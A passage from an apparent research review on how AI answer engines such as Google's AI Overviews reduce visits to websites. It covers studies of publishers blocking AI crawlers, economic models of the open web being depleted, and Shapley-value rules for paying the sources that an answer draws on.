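Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks away from websites, as Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, an article that sides with Pew. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Google argues that overviews make searching easier, which can lead people to search more and find useful pages through the links. Total visits could then rise even as the click rate falls.

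Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues model this argument formally in *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?* Two of the four work for the European Commission. In their model, a search engine filters out people who would be a poor match for a page, while an AI summary also gives people useful information before they click. The summary lowers the share of people who click and the number of pages they read afterwards. Total visits can still rise if the summary also puts the page in front of many more people. Their abstract describes a test with weekly traffic data from many websites but gives no results, so this remains a prediction for now.

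To make up for the 38% of clicks lost in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people would have to make about 60% more searches of that kind, but over two weeks they made no more than usual. Searches could still increase over a longer period, as people learn that Google can answer harder questions, but the increase would have to reach that same 60%.

An individual site could still gain visits overall if AI Overviews cited it for questions where it had never ranked well. This may have happened to parts of Reddit, but Wikipedia lost search visits even though it is one of the sites that AI Overviews cite most.

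Google also says that the remaining clicks are worth more. By the same arithmetic, each one would have to bring in about 60% more money to make up for the loss. A shop could gain that much if the people who still click are the ones ready to buy. This seems less likely for a newspaper paid per advertisement shown, since the experiment found no sign of longer visits. Outsiders cannot fully test either argument, because only Google knows how many clicks it sends to the whole web and how this has changed.

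### Pages crawled for each visitor

Some critics compare what AI companies take from websites with what they send back. According to Quartz's *The AI era means the internet is splitting in two*, Cloudflare found that OpenAI's crawlers visited websites 1,500 times for every person OpenAI sent there. For Anthropic, the figure was 60,000. Google's crawlers once made about two visits for every person Google sent.

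Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells website owners tools to block AI crawlers or charge them. TollBit, which publishes similar ratios, also makes its money by charging AI companies for access. The counts may still be accurate, and Cloudflare can observe crawlers that most researchers can't. But Quartz's article is undated and the AI companies have changed their products a lot, so the numbers may be out of date.

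The ratio is also a poor measure of lost readers. It combines pages fetched for training with pages fetched to answer a question. A company that trains large models but has few search users will have a very poor ratio even if its answers include many links. A company could also improve its ratio by storing pages and fetching them less often, without sending anyone an extra visitor. If an engine fetched the amateur gardener's tomato page once, kept a copy, and used it in 10,000 answers that led to one visit, it would have a good ratio of one to one.

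The counts may also miss some visits from AI products, because browsers don't always report where a visitor came from. The ratios are most useful for showing the load crawling puts on a website, which has to serve every page a crawler requests whether or not a reader follows.

### What publishers report

The Economist's *Artificial Intelligence is killing the web. Can anything save it?* describes "alarming drops" in traffic to news publishers, forums and reference sites. Such reports deserve attention as individual cases, but they can't show how much of the loss is due to AI. Publishers in dispute with Google have good reason to publicise their losses, and publishers whose traffic is growing have less reason to talk about it.

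Long-term figures have a similar problem. PPC Land's *your favorite website might be rotting away* reports that traffic to the web's most established sites fell by over 11% in five years, citing data from the analytics company Similarweb. Google had offered AI Overviews for less than two of those years, and some readers may have moved to video or social media.

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) found that search visits to 30 large news sites held steady until May 2024, while fewer people came to the sites directly. After that, both declined. The timing fits AI Overviews, but Google also made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, and either could have reduced search visits. The earlier fall in direct visits can't have come from AI Overviews.

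In discussing traffic data from hundreds of European websites, IAB Europe, a trade body for digital advertising, says publishers can't tell from their own records which readers got their answer from AI and which changed their habits for other reasons. People may also be asking AI questions they would never have typed into a search engine, in which case no website lost a visit.

### Blocking AI crawlers

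Many news publishers responded to AI by trying to keep its crawlers out. A website can do this by listing the crawlers in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated programs may fetch. From mid-2023, about three-quarters of the large news sites that Zhao and Berman studied blocked at least one OpenAI crawler. Fewer than a tenth of the top retail sites blocked AI crawlers, perhaps because retailers are happy for chatbots to describe their products.

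Zhao and Berman compared sites that had blocked crawlers with sites that hadn't yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. Three separate sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, including a panel that records only human browsing, so the drop wasn't just a loss of crawler visits.

This evidence is limited. Only the estimate from Similarweb's data was clearly different from zero, and its margin of error ranged from a loss of less than 1% to a loss of about 13%. The human panel's estimate was also consistent with a small gain. After about 20 weeks the effect was no longer statistically significant, and sites ranked below the top 100 showed no loss. The main sample had only 30 sites, just six of which never blocked.

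It is also unclear how blocking could have reduced visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman limited their main analysis to the period before May 2024, when AI services sent publishers very few visitors. They suggest that AI answers mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit those sites directly. But blocking a crawler doesn't change models that have already been trained, so the effect would have to come from the few products that fetched pages at the time. These seem too small to explain a 7% loss within six weeks.

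The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Traffic hadn't been falling unusually before the sites blocked crawlers, and 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around that time. A publisher could still have introduced a paywall or redesigned its pages in the same month, and its robots.txt file wouldn't necessarily show either change.

Blocking probably has different effects now than it did in 2023, because AI answers have many more users and more links. A site that blocks a search crawler can lose citations and visits that barely existed then. Blocking may also affect readers. McKay and Spina (2026) argue in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that reliable information is becoming harder to find. If reputable publishers block AI crawlers and careless ones don't, answers will draw more on the careless ones.

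### Changes in pages and hiring

Zhao and Berman also looked for signs that publishers had begun to produce more text, perhaps with the help of AI, but found none. Compared with large retail sites, news pages gained about 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Advertising and tracking components increased by 50%. The number of text sections fell by about 31%, although this could be due to chance.

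Zhao and Berman interpret this as an attempt to offer things that a language model can't easily copy. But publishers might equally be adding advertising to earn more from each remaining reader. We can't distinguish between these motives by counting page elements, and a redesign can change the number of elements without changing what people read.

The newspapers in the study advertised fewer jobs of every kind, but advertisements for writers and editors fell more slowly than the rest. That could change if traffic keeps falling, since publishers may take years to adjust their staff to lower income.

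### Contributions to volunteer sites

Volunteers can react faster than companies because they can stop contributing at any time. The clearest fall in activity has been at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions dropped by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, as described by Zhang and colleagues. Padilla and colleagues found that people who started using chatbots visited the site less.

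ChatGPT could not yet fetch web pages during those six months, so better links in its answers would not have prevented this loss. A programmer who gets working code from a chatbot doesn't need to post a question, so nobody writes a public answer that others can find. Some of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered many times, so the loss of useful material could be smaller than 25%.

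The evidence from Wikipedia is more mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study in which Lyu and colleagues examined popular articles created shortly before ChatGPT's release. Articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than others, but the evidence that people edited them less was weaker. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in visits to Wikipedia among people who started using chatbots. Earlier research suggests that a larger audience encourages people to contribute. The loss of search visits since AI Overviews arrived could therefore eventually reduce editing, but no study has yet measured this.

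Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's communities after ChatGPT's release comparable to Stack Overflow's, and they credit the stronger social ties among Reddit's users. People who come partly for each other's company have a reason to stay even when a chatbot can answer their questions. Zhang and colleagues link the later rise in Reddit comments to AI Overviews, but they found no clear change in the number of new posts.

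## Economic models: when lost visits reduce what gets written

If lost visits lead people to write less, readers lose too, including those who prefer AI answers. The evidence that people are writing less is thin so far. Programmers post fewer questions on Stack Overflow, but large newspapers have not cut writers faster than other staff, and the evidence that people edit Wikipedia less is mixed. Economists have built models to work out how large the damage could become and what it would depend on.

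In these models, an answer engine's operator benefits from a page as soon as the engine uses it, but bears little of the loss if people stop writing such pages. Suppose the amateur gardener gives up the tomato trial because nobody visits any more. The engine still has six years of results, so its answers stay good until seed companies bring out varieties that nobody has tested. The loss then falls on every engine operator and every grower who would have used the results. Economists call this an externality, a loss that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. The problem was milder with ordinary search, because the link that helped the reader also rewarded the writer with a visit.

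### The open web as a fishery

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, treats the pages that crawlers can reach as a shared resource like a fishery, which anyone can take from and nobody pays to maintain. The key variable in the model is the extraction rate *e*, the share of a page's value that an answer engine keeps without sending a visit back. It is 0 for a traditional search engine and 1 for an engine that answers every query itself and sends no visits to sources.

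Each publisher has a quality *q* between 0 and 1 and decides whether to let the engine's crawler in:

income if open = *r*(1 − *e*)*q*

income if closed = *wq* − *k*

Here *r* is what publishers earn from search visits per unit of quality, *w* is what they earn from alternatives such as subscriptions, and *k* is the fixed cost of closing. Peyronnet assumes that *r* > *w* > *k* but does not estimate any of them from data. The example below therefore uses illustrative values of *r* = 1, *w* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.2, and assumes that publishers are spread evenly over the range of quality.

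At an extraction rate of 0.7, the best publisher earns 0.3 by staying open and 0.4 by closing, so it closes. A publisher of quality 0.5 earns 0.15 open and 0.10 closed, so it stays open. The best publishers close first because subscription income grows with quality, while the cost of closing is the same for everyone. No publisher closes until *e* passes 1 − (*w* − *k*)/*r*, which is 0.6 here. When *e* is between 0.4 and 0.6, subscriptions pay more than search per unit of quality, but not by enough to cover the fixed cost of closing.

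The volume of open content, *N*, then changes over time as

d*N*/d*t* = *n*(*e*) × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) − λ(*e*) × *N*

where *n* is the rate at which publishers' income pays for new content, λ is the rate at which existing content loses its value, and *K* is the most content the web could support, given limits such as readers' attention. A higher extraction rate lowers *n*, because open publishers earn less and the best ones leave. It also raises λ, because Peyronnet assumes that publishers will move towards things an engine can't usefully extract, such as live data, which go out of date quickly. If *n* is larger than λ, the volume settles at

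*N* = *K*(1 − λ(*e*)/*n*(*e*)).

If not, it shrinks towards zero. For the illustration, let *n*(*e*) = 0.4(1 − *e*)*m*(*e*) and λ(*e*) = 0.04 + 0.04*e*, where *m*(*e*) is the integral of *q* over the open publishers and equals 0.5 when all are open.

| Extraction rate | Renewal, *n* | Decay, λ | Long-run volume | Publishers who have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.80*K* | None |
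| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.052 | 0.63*K* | None |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.40*K* | None |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.20*K* | None |
| 0.62 | 0.063 | 0.065 | Zero | Best 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.068 | Zero | Best third |

Three-quarters of the volume is gone before any publisher leaves, so lost income and faster decay cause most of the decline in this case. Departures only lower the threshold from about 0.67, where it would be if nobody could leave, to 0.62. A volume of zero doesn't mean that all writing has stopped, since the publishers who closed may still write for their subscribers.

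### Short-sighted engines, competition and users

Peyronnet next asks what extraction rate an engine would choose. The engine's payoff is *e* times the average quality of open publishers times the volume of content. A far-sighted engine maximises the long-run average of this payoff and always keeps the rate below the threshold, because its payoff would be zero if the web were empty. A short-sighted engine takes today's volume as given. It has no reason to limit extraction until publishers start leaving, because until then a higher rate improves its answers with no visible downside.

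With the illustrative numbers, the far-sighted engine chooses a rate of 0.42 and the short-sighted one 0.60. If an engine switched from the first rate to the second, its payoff would jump by 42%, then decline as the web shrank, and end up 44% below where it started. The web barely survives this. If each unit of income produced a quarter less new content, the threshold would fall to 0.58 and the same short-sighted engine would empty the web.

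Competition makes even far-sighted engines take more. When several engines draw on the same pages, each gets the full benefit of raising its own rate but shares the damage with the others. As the number of engines grows, their rate approaches the threshold and their combined payoff approaches zero, a result economists first worked out for fisheries. The general proof also assumes that each further rise in the rate does at least as much damage as the one before. The illustrative numbers meet this condition at all rates below 0.60, which include every far-sighted rate in the table below.

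Peyronnet also adds users to the model, who always prefer a direct answer to a visit if the web stays the same. For example, suppose a visit is worth half as much to a user as a direct answer, and a direct answer is worth as much to the user as to the engine.

| Who sets the rate | Extraction rate | Long-run volume |
|---|---|---|
| Users, in their own long-run interest | 0.18 | 0.71*K* |
| A planner who adds the users' benefit to the engine's | 0.33 | 0.60*K* |
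| One far-sighted engine | 0.42 | 0.51*K* |
| Two far-sighted engines | 0.50 | 0.40*K* |
| Five far-sighted engines | 0.58 | 0.26*K* |
| One short-sighted engine | 0.60 | 0.20*K* |

Users would be best off with the lowest rate, but in each search they prefer a higher one. One person's clicks have no noticeable effect on the web, so no user has a reason to accept a lower rate. An engine that tested its designs by user satisfaction would also set the rate too high, because a test lasting a few weeks measures how convenient the answers are while the web stays practically unchanged. Agarwal and Sen's experiment has the same limit. The planner's total leaves out publishers' income, and including it would make the best rate even lower.

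The outcome is worst when short-sighted engines compete. With the illustrative numbers and more than 15 engines, each does best by keeping all the visits, whatever the others do, and the web ends up with no content.

These results seem to favour a dominant engine, because it would bear more of the damage it causes. But engines in this model don't pay for content, so the model leaves out the main way competition could help publishers, which is by making engines bid for their pages. A dominant search engine may be able to get those pages free because publishers can't do without its traffic.

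Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, also find that a search engine can harm itself. In their model, creators compete for visitors and decide how much effort to put in. When they ran the model with real click data, AI Overviews reduced the search engine's long-term profit, and citing or paying creators could raise it again. The model assumes how creators respond to losing clicks, so this isn't evidence that Google has lost money.

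Peyronnet suggests that engines could commit to sending sources a minimum flow of visits, or make the full detail of an answer available only through the link. Payments would help fund new pages, but they would not by themselves solve the problem of competition between engines, since each would still gain by taking more at the others' expense.

### Losing the evidence of which pages are good

Visits also give a search engine information it can use to rank pages. If people stay and read the gardener's page but go straight back to the results from the seed merchant's page, the search engine can rank the gardener's page higher. When an AI answer replaces both visits, nobody gets this information.

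*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this second loss. In the model, an AI platform that gives too little weight to the production of future content sends too few visitors to websites. Information that is costly to produce can then become "subcritical", a term from nuclear physics for a chain reaction that dies out because each round sets off a smaller one. Web content would then no longer bring in enough to replace itself.

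Chan shows that this decline can happen even if publishers are truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and users behave rationally, so better fact-checking alone would not prevent it. The decline can also reinforce itself. With fewer visits to learn from, ordinary search gets worse at telling good pages from bad ones, so more people turn to AI answers, which reduces visits further.

How much this matters probably depends on the page. A popular page would still get plenty of visits from Google after losing 38% of them, but a page like the gardener's might go from ten visits a month to six, which is too few to learn much from. Engines can also collect other signals, such as follow-up questions and ratings, but these mostly concern the answer and don't show which sources deserved the credit. Clicks were never a perfect guide to quality either, since misleading headlines also attract them.

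Chan's main remedy for the lost income is a visitor-replacement royalty, which pays websites what the missing visits would have earned. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 230 per 1,000 searches. If a visit were worth two cents to a website, the royalty would be $4.60 per 1,000 searches. A fee per crawl, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many readers stay on the search engine instead of visiting the website.

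Deciding who should receive the money is harder. The sites that lose visitors are the ones people would have clicked in the ordinary results, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite a largely different set of pages. A royalty shared among the cited pages could miss many of the sites that lost readers. The unit of payment is also in dispute, since *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) argues that answers no longer use whole articles. The gardener earns nothing from visits, so a royalty based on the market value of those visits might also pay nothing.

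To replace the lost information about quality, Chan proposes auditing where information came from and the information humans provide. Chan also proposes compensation for "keystone" topics, presumably those on which much other content depends. These measures could matter as much as the royalty, because money alone wouldn't show which pages a search engine should rank highly.

### Cheaper writing and combined knowledge

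AI can also increase what people publish. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, models two benefits that Peyronnet leaves out: AI makes pages cheaper to produce, and it can combine knowledge scattered over many of them. Users choose between an AI chatbot and the web, and creators publish a page if the visitors they expect would cover its cost. The result is

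pages with AI = pages without AI / ((1 − η)(1 + φ))

where η is the share of production costs that AI saves and φ measures how well it combines information. A share φ/(1 + φ) of users choose the chatbot. If φ is 0.25, a fifth of users leave the web, and with no cost savings the number of pages falls by a fifth. A 20% saving would exactly cancel this out. In general, the number of pages grows only if the share of costs saved is larger than the share of users lost.

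Krasowski then calculates the average quality of what people read, counting both web pages and AI answers. When AI is weak, improving it lowers average quality, because it draws users away from websites without giving them much in return. Cheaper production also lowers average quality at this stage, since it mostly adds poor pages that weren't worth publishing before. Once AI is good enough, both effects reverse, and average quality eventually exceeds that of a web without AI. The recent declines at sites such as Stack Overflow could therefore be temporary.

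This optimistic result follows too easily from the way the model measures AI quality. Every extra page improves the AI, even if the page is poor or a copy, so AI needs fewer users to reach the turning point on a larger web. If AI saves no costs, and the parameters for the spread of quality and the strength of personal taste are 3 and 1, AI improves average quality once 13% of users choose it on a web of about seven pages. With about 670 pages, 0.13% is enough. On a web of billions of pages, practically any AI would reach the turning point. Krasowski acknowledges that real developers try to keep low-quality text out of their models.

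Quality also rises in the model as φ grows, even as the number of pages shrinks towards zero. A very capable AI couldn't work out which tomatoes died last summer if nobody had written it down, though it might well reach new conclusions from a small amount of evidence.

AI is also likely to save some publishers more work than others. It can help the gardener write up the results of the trial, but most of the work is growing tomatoes for six summers. A magazine that reprints the results in a round-up can save more, because most of its work is writing. AI could therefore increase the number of pages while reducing the share that contain anything new. However, Zhao and Berman found that large news sites did not respond to ChatGPT by publishing more text.

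### Do the best publishers leave?

Google lets websites leave AI Overviews without losing their rank in ordinary search, through a setting that became available to all sites worldwide on 31 August 2026. Before the setting existed, a site could stay out only by giving up search traffic. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, looked for sites that used it in the first eleven weeks.

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in the ordinary results but that overviews no longer cited. The only site known to have left, that of the marketing firm Zyppy, fits this pattern. Shortly before it left, overviews cited it on six of the ten results pages where it ranked in the top ten, and while it was out, on none of seven.

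Almost no other sites seem to have left. Liu looked most closely at sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since they had the clearest record of refusing AI. A week after the change, overviews still cited more than 99.5% of 14,871 such sites, and the share of uncited sites had not risen by mid-November. The method could miss sites that withdrew only some of their pages or left for just a few weeks, but it would probably have detected a large number of sites leaving.

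This is consistent with Peyronnet's model, in which nobody leaves below a certain extraction rate, but it suggests that the model omits an important reason to stay. A site that leaves doesn't get its lost clicks back, because the overview still appears and draws on other sources. It also loses any clicks its own citation brought. A publisher might therefore want every site to leave together but have no reason to leave on its own.

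The evidence that good publishers leave first comes mainly from robots.txt files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Many of these rules target crawlers that collect training data, which a site can block without losing search traffic. Liu's results show that sites can refuse to supply training data and still choose to appear in AI answers. The pattern Peyronnet describes may therefore hold for training data but not yet for the pages behind AI Overviews.

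*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, blocked other AI companies' crawlers but admitted those of OpenAI, with which they had licensing agreements. Peyronnet's basic model doesn't include such deals, because its publishers can only be open for free or closed. If the engine paid open publishers a tenth of what full search traffic would bring them, the long-run volume in the illustrative case with *e* at 0.6 would rise from 0.20*K* to 0.36*K*.

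### One rate for very different sites

Peyronnet calls the extraction rate "an aggregate". It stands for the share of visits that answers replace, the share of value that the engine keeps, and the pressure that publishers feel. These three quantities can differ a great deal. An engine might replace 40% of a newspaper's search visits but reduce its income by only 10%, if the lost visitors rarely subscribed.

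Even for visits alone, it is unclear which measure of loss to use as *e*, and the choice changes the long-run volume in the illustrative case. Agarwal and Sen's 38% loss of clicks gives 0.55*K*, while their 19% loss across all searches gives 0.71*K*. The 5% loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate for Wikipedia gives 0.78*K*, close to the 0.80*K* for traditional search.

For some sites, the rate might be negative. Comments on Reddit rose after Google expanded AI Overviews, and Zhang and colleagues found the largest relative gains in small and mid-sized communities. If visits to Reddit also rose, one rate could not describe both Reddit and Wikipedia.

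People also write for reasons other than income. *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) models volunteers who answer each other's questions on a public site. AI can shrink the site's archive by solving problems privately, so fewer people post questions. It can also give the volunteers better things to do, so fewer of the posted questions get answers. A smaller archive can then become self-sustaining, even though nobody in the model needs advertising money.

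Sun's model suggests a way to tell whether a site is losing only questions or also the people who answer them. If questions decline but the share that get answered holds steady or rises, people are mostly taking their questions elsewhere. If that share also declines, the site is losing answerers too. Encouraging users to publish solutions they found with AI would help make up for the lost questions, but it wouldn't bring back the volunteers. The 25% fall in questions on Stack Overflow doesn't show which is happening there, because the figure doesn't include how many questions were answered.

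### Why the threshold is not a forecast

The data provide less evidence about the remaining parts of Peyronnet's model. The interactive elements that Zhao and Berman found on news pages can stay useful for years, so they aren't evidence that content now goes out of date faster. Their finding on newsroom jobs is some evidence against an early collapse in production, but their main analysis ends just as AI Overviews arrive.

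In the model, also, only search income pays for new pages. Direct visits, newsletters and donations can pay for writing too, though they don't affect the choice between open and closed, because a publisher gets them either way. In the illustrative case, decay never exceeds 0.08, so there would be no threshold if this other income kept the renewal rate above that figure.

The threshold depends on an assumption borrowed from fisheries, that new content is proportional to existing content, just as the number of young fish depends on the number of adults. This is partly reasonable, since writers build on earlier work and an active site attracts contributors, but someone can start a website about tomatoes even if every other gardening site has closed. If new content depended only on income and on the room left for more, the volume would settle at *Kn*/(*n* + λ). With the same illustrative numbers,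 that is 0.56*K* at an extraction rate of 0.6 and 0.28*K* at 0.7. The web would still shrink a great deal, but it would not suddenly collapse at a threshold.

Even where a threshold exists, the decline after crossing it may be gradual and reversible. If the rates in the illustrative case are annual and the extraction rate is 0.7, the web's volume halves about every 17 years, or slightly faster. Engines could still reverse the decline by lowering their rate in the meantime. The figure of 0.62 therefore doesn't show how close the real web is to collapse. Estimating that would require measuring how much less people write for each visit they lose, which none of the traffic studies does.

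## Payment rules tested on real answers: how to divide money among sources

A royalty like the one Chan proposes would set aside money for each answer, and someone would then have to divide it among the sources. Suppose an answer about tomatoes and blight draws on three pages. The amateur gardener's page reports which varieties survived the trial, a magazine's page reprints that result, and a university's page explains when blight usually arrives. The answer gives both facts, and readers find them equally useful.

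The simplest rule is to pay each page a third of the money. The gardener and the magazine then together receive two-thirds for one fact, and the university receives one-third for the other. If nine more websites copied the trial results and the engine fetched them all, the university's share would fall to a twelfth, although the answer would be no better.

An engine could instead pay pages by relevance, meaning how closely their text matches the question. But software usually scores each page separately, so a copy of the gardener's page would score as high as the original. An engine that paid a fee for every page it fetched would also pay for copies. Ye and Yoganarasimhan object that all three rules reward "visibility, volume, or access" instead of what a page adds to the answer.

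Paying each page for what the answer would lose without it has the opposite problem. As in the document-removal tests, the gardener and the magazine would both get nothing, because either page can replace the other. The university would get half the money, and the other half would go unpaid.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. It treats the pages as if they arrived one at a time, credits each with what it adds to the pages already there, and averages the result over every possible order of arrival. The gardener's page adds the trial results only if it arrives before the magazine's, which happens in half of the orders. Since each fact is worth half the money, the gardener and the magazine get a quarter each and the university gets half. Extra copies of the trial results would share the half paid for that fact, so they would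 no longer reduce the university's payment.

In general, let *n* be the number of pages and *v*(*T*) the value of an answer written only from the set of pages *T*. The Shapley value of page *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*)],

where the sum covers every set *T* that leaves out page *i*, and |*T*| is the number of pages in it. The second bracket is what page *i* adds to that set. The first is the share of orders in which exactly those pages arrive before page *i*. For example, the university's page alone comes before the gardener's in one order out of six.

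Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties: it pays out the full value of the answer, pays equally useful pages the same, pays nothing to pages that never add anything, and gives payments that can be added up across questions. People often call the rule fair for these reasons, but it ignores what a page cost to produce. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that an article from a war zone can cost far more to write than one about a local film screening. If the two were equally useful, they would earn the same.

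The rule also requires a lot of computation, because the engine must write and grade a separate answer for every possible combination of pages. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n pages, which is 7 for three pages, 255 for eight and more than a million for twenty.

### Grouping similar pages

Ye and Yoganarasimhan measured these costs using Amazon reviews. They chose 24 products and wrote two questions about each, such as whether a game controller was of good quality. For each question, they retrieved the eight most relevant reviews and had GPT-4o write a summary from each of the 255 possible combinations of those reviews. GPT-4o then graded each summary four times, from 0 to 10, on how well it covered the information.

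The exact calculation cost about $1.30 per question. The researchers cite figures for Perplexity in early 2025 which imply that the company earned about two cents per question, so the calculation would have cost over 60 times the revenue it was supposed to divide.

Their Cluster Shapley method reduces computation by grouping similar reviews. A language model turns the relevant content of each review into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The method groups reviews whose embeddings differ by less than a chosen limit, treats each group as one long document, and calculates a Shapley value for each group. The reviews in a group share its value equally.

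The eight reviews of the game controller formed six groups, which reduced the number of combinations from 255 to 63. One group had two reviews that were almost entirely praise for the low price. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave them 0.58 each.

The table compares the methods on all 48 questions. An average review was worth 1.08 points. The last column follows from the errors, since every point overpaid to one review is underpaid to another.

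| Method | Cost, compared with the exact calculation | Average error per review, in points | Money that goes to the wrong reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Almost nothing | 0.33 | 15% |
| Split by relevance | Almost nothing | 0.34 | 16% |
| Cluster Shapley, very broad groups | 2% | 0.23 | 11% |
| Cluster Shapley, medium groups | 18% | 0.19 | 9% |
| Cluster Shapley, narrow groups | 60% | 0.09 | 4% |

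The equal split and the split by relevance misdirect about the same amount of money. The equal split looks much worse in the percentage errors that Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasise (158% against 32%), because those errors depend heavily on reviews worth almost nothing, where a small overpayment is a huge percentage. Cluster Shapley does better than both rules, but its most accurate setting in the table saves only 40% of the computation, and the setting that saves the most still misdirects about a ninth of the money.

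Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that an engine value the sources for only a random sample of questions and pay sources according to the results. If it sampled one question in a thousand, even the exact method would cost only about a tenth of a cent per question, averaged over all questions. Sampling would work well for a large newspaper but badly for the gardener. If the gardener's page contributed to 800 answers, there would be a 45% chance that none of them was in the sample.

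### Dividing the answer into points

MaxShapley, the method of Patel and colleagues, avoids writing all those extra answers. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources *I* is then

*U*(*I*) = Σ *w*ⱼ × max *v*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢⱼ is the score of source *i* on point *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that point, and the maximum is over the sources in the set. In other words, each point counts only as much as its best source supports it.

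With this definition, computing the exact Shapley values takes only sorting and arithmetic. Say the gardener's page supports a point with a score of 1.0 and the magazine's vaguer version scores 0.6. The two pages share the first 0.6 equally, and the gardener keeps the other 0.4, so the gardener gets 0.7 and the magazine 0.3. This method needs one score per source for each point, whereas the full method's work doubles with each added source.

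Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO). Each question came with six sources, and two people marked which ones were relevant. On MuSiQue, the sources MaxShapley ranked highest had an overlap of 0.88 with those the two people marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley processed 5.4% as much text as the full Shapley calculation. KernelSHAP, the best of the existing shortcuts they tried, had to process 15 times as much text as MaxShapley for similar quality.

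MaxShapley's rankings agreed less well with the full calculation on MS MARCO, which has messier web text. But the full calculation is not a very reliable standard. In one case, the grading model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing. On two of the three datasets, MaxShapley matched people's judgements better than the full calculation did.

### An index of facts

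Both methods divide money only among the pages the engine fetched. If it fetched the magazine's reprint and the university's page but missed the gardener's, the magazine would get the money for the trial results under either method, and the gardener would get nothing.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, by Markus Mobius and 14 colleagues, proposes a way to solve this for news. Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks every article into short statements called "lego blocks". News blocks record events, and commentary blocks record opinions, reactions or context. Each commentary block stays attached to the event it concerns, since a sentence like "This decision was a mistake" means little unless the reader knows which decision it refers to.

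Software then merges blocks that express the same thing into a shared index, which lists every publisher that carried each block and when. The engine still searches for articles, but the model receives their blocks instead of their full text and cites the ones it uses. The engine can then look up whom to pay, including publishers whose articles it didn't fetch. Sending merged blocks also reduced the text in the model's prompts by 54%, because each fact appeared only once.

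Mobius and colleagues compare three ways to divide the money. The equal-shares rule splits the payment for each block among all the publishers that carried it. The first-publication rule pays only the publisher that carried it first. The third rule pays for indispensability. It treats an incomplete answer as worthless, so a source earns credit only in the orders where adding it completes the answer. The gardener completes the answer in only one of the six orders, when the university comes first and the magazine last.

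| Rule | Gardener (trial results, first) | Magazine (trial results, later) | University (timing of blight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of each fact | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First publication | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Indispensability | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

All three rules are Shapley values, but one rewards supplying a fact, another supplying it first, and the third completing the set. A promise to pay sources their Shapley value therefore doesn't settle whether the gardener gets a sixth of the money or half. This matters because Parallel (2026), which runs a search service for AI agents, says it pays sources by an estimate of their Shapley value, with more for content that is "hard to replace".

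### Results for one weekend of war news

Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on questions that people put to a major search engine during one hour on 28 June 2026. All the questions were about the war between the United States and Iran. That weekend, Iran attacked container ships despite a ceasefire, and the United States retaliated. The engine fetched about 12 articles per question, and 1,974 of the answers cited at least one block. The index covered 1,375 publishers. The researchers had classed 137 of them as premium, meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations.

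| | Counting only the articles fetched for each question | Counting the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Average publishers per cited block | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Cited blocks with only one publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |
| Premium publishers' share, equal shares | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Premium publishers' share, first publication | 53.4% to 54.1% | 46.3% to 49.6% |

When only the fetched articles count, most blocks seem to come from a single publisher, so the choice of payment rule hardly matters. Counting the whole index shows how much publishers repeat each other, and the rules then give different results. Premium publishers received 49.6% under the indispensability rule, almost the same as the highest estimate under the first-publication rule, but the two rules often favoured different outlets.

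Publishers repeat news far more than commentary. A cited news block had 35.1 publishers on average, and a commentary block had 5.6. Under the equal-shares rule, premium publishers therefore get 47.7% of the money for commentary but 38.0% for news. The first-publication rule mostly closes this gap. One premium outlet got 0.6% of all the money under equal shares and 4.7% under first publication, because many other publishers had repeated facts it reported first.

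The paper argues that an index is needed to reward original reporting. But premium publishers as a group did best without it, receiving about 54% when only fetched articles counted. That was 12 points more than under equal shares with the whole index and 4 to 7 points more than under first publication. The search engine tended to fetch premium articles, while the index also pays smaller publishers whose articles the search engine didn't fetch. Some large newspapers might well prefer the cruder system of paying only for fetched articles.

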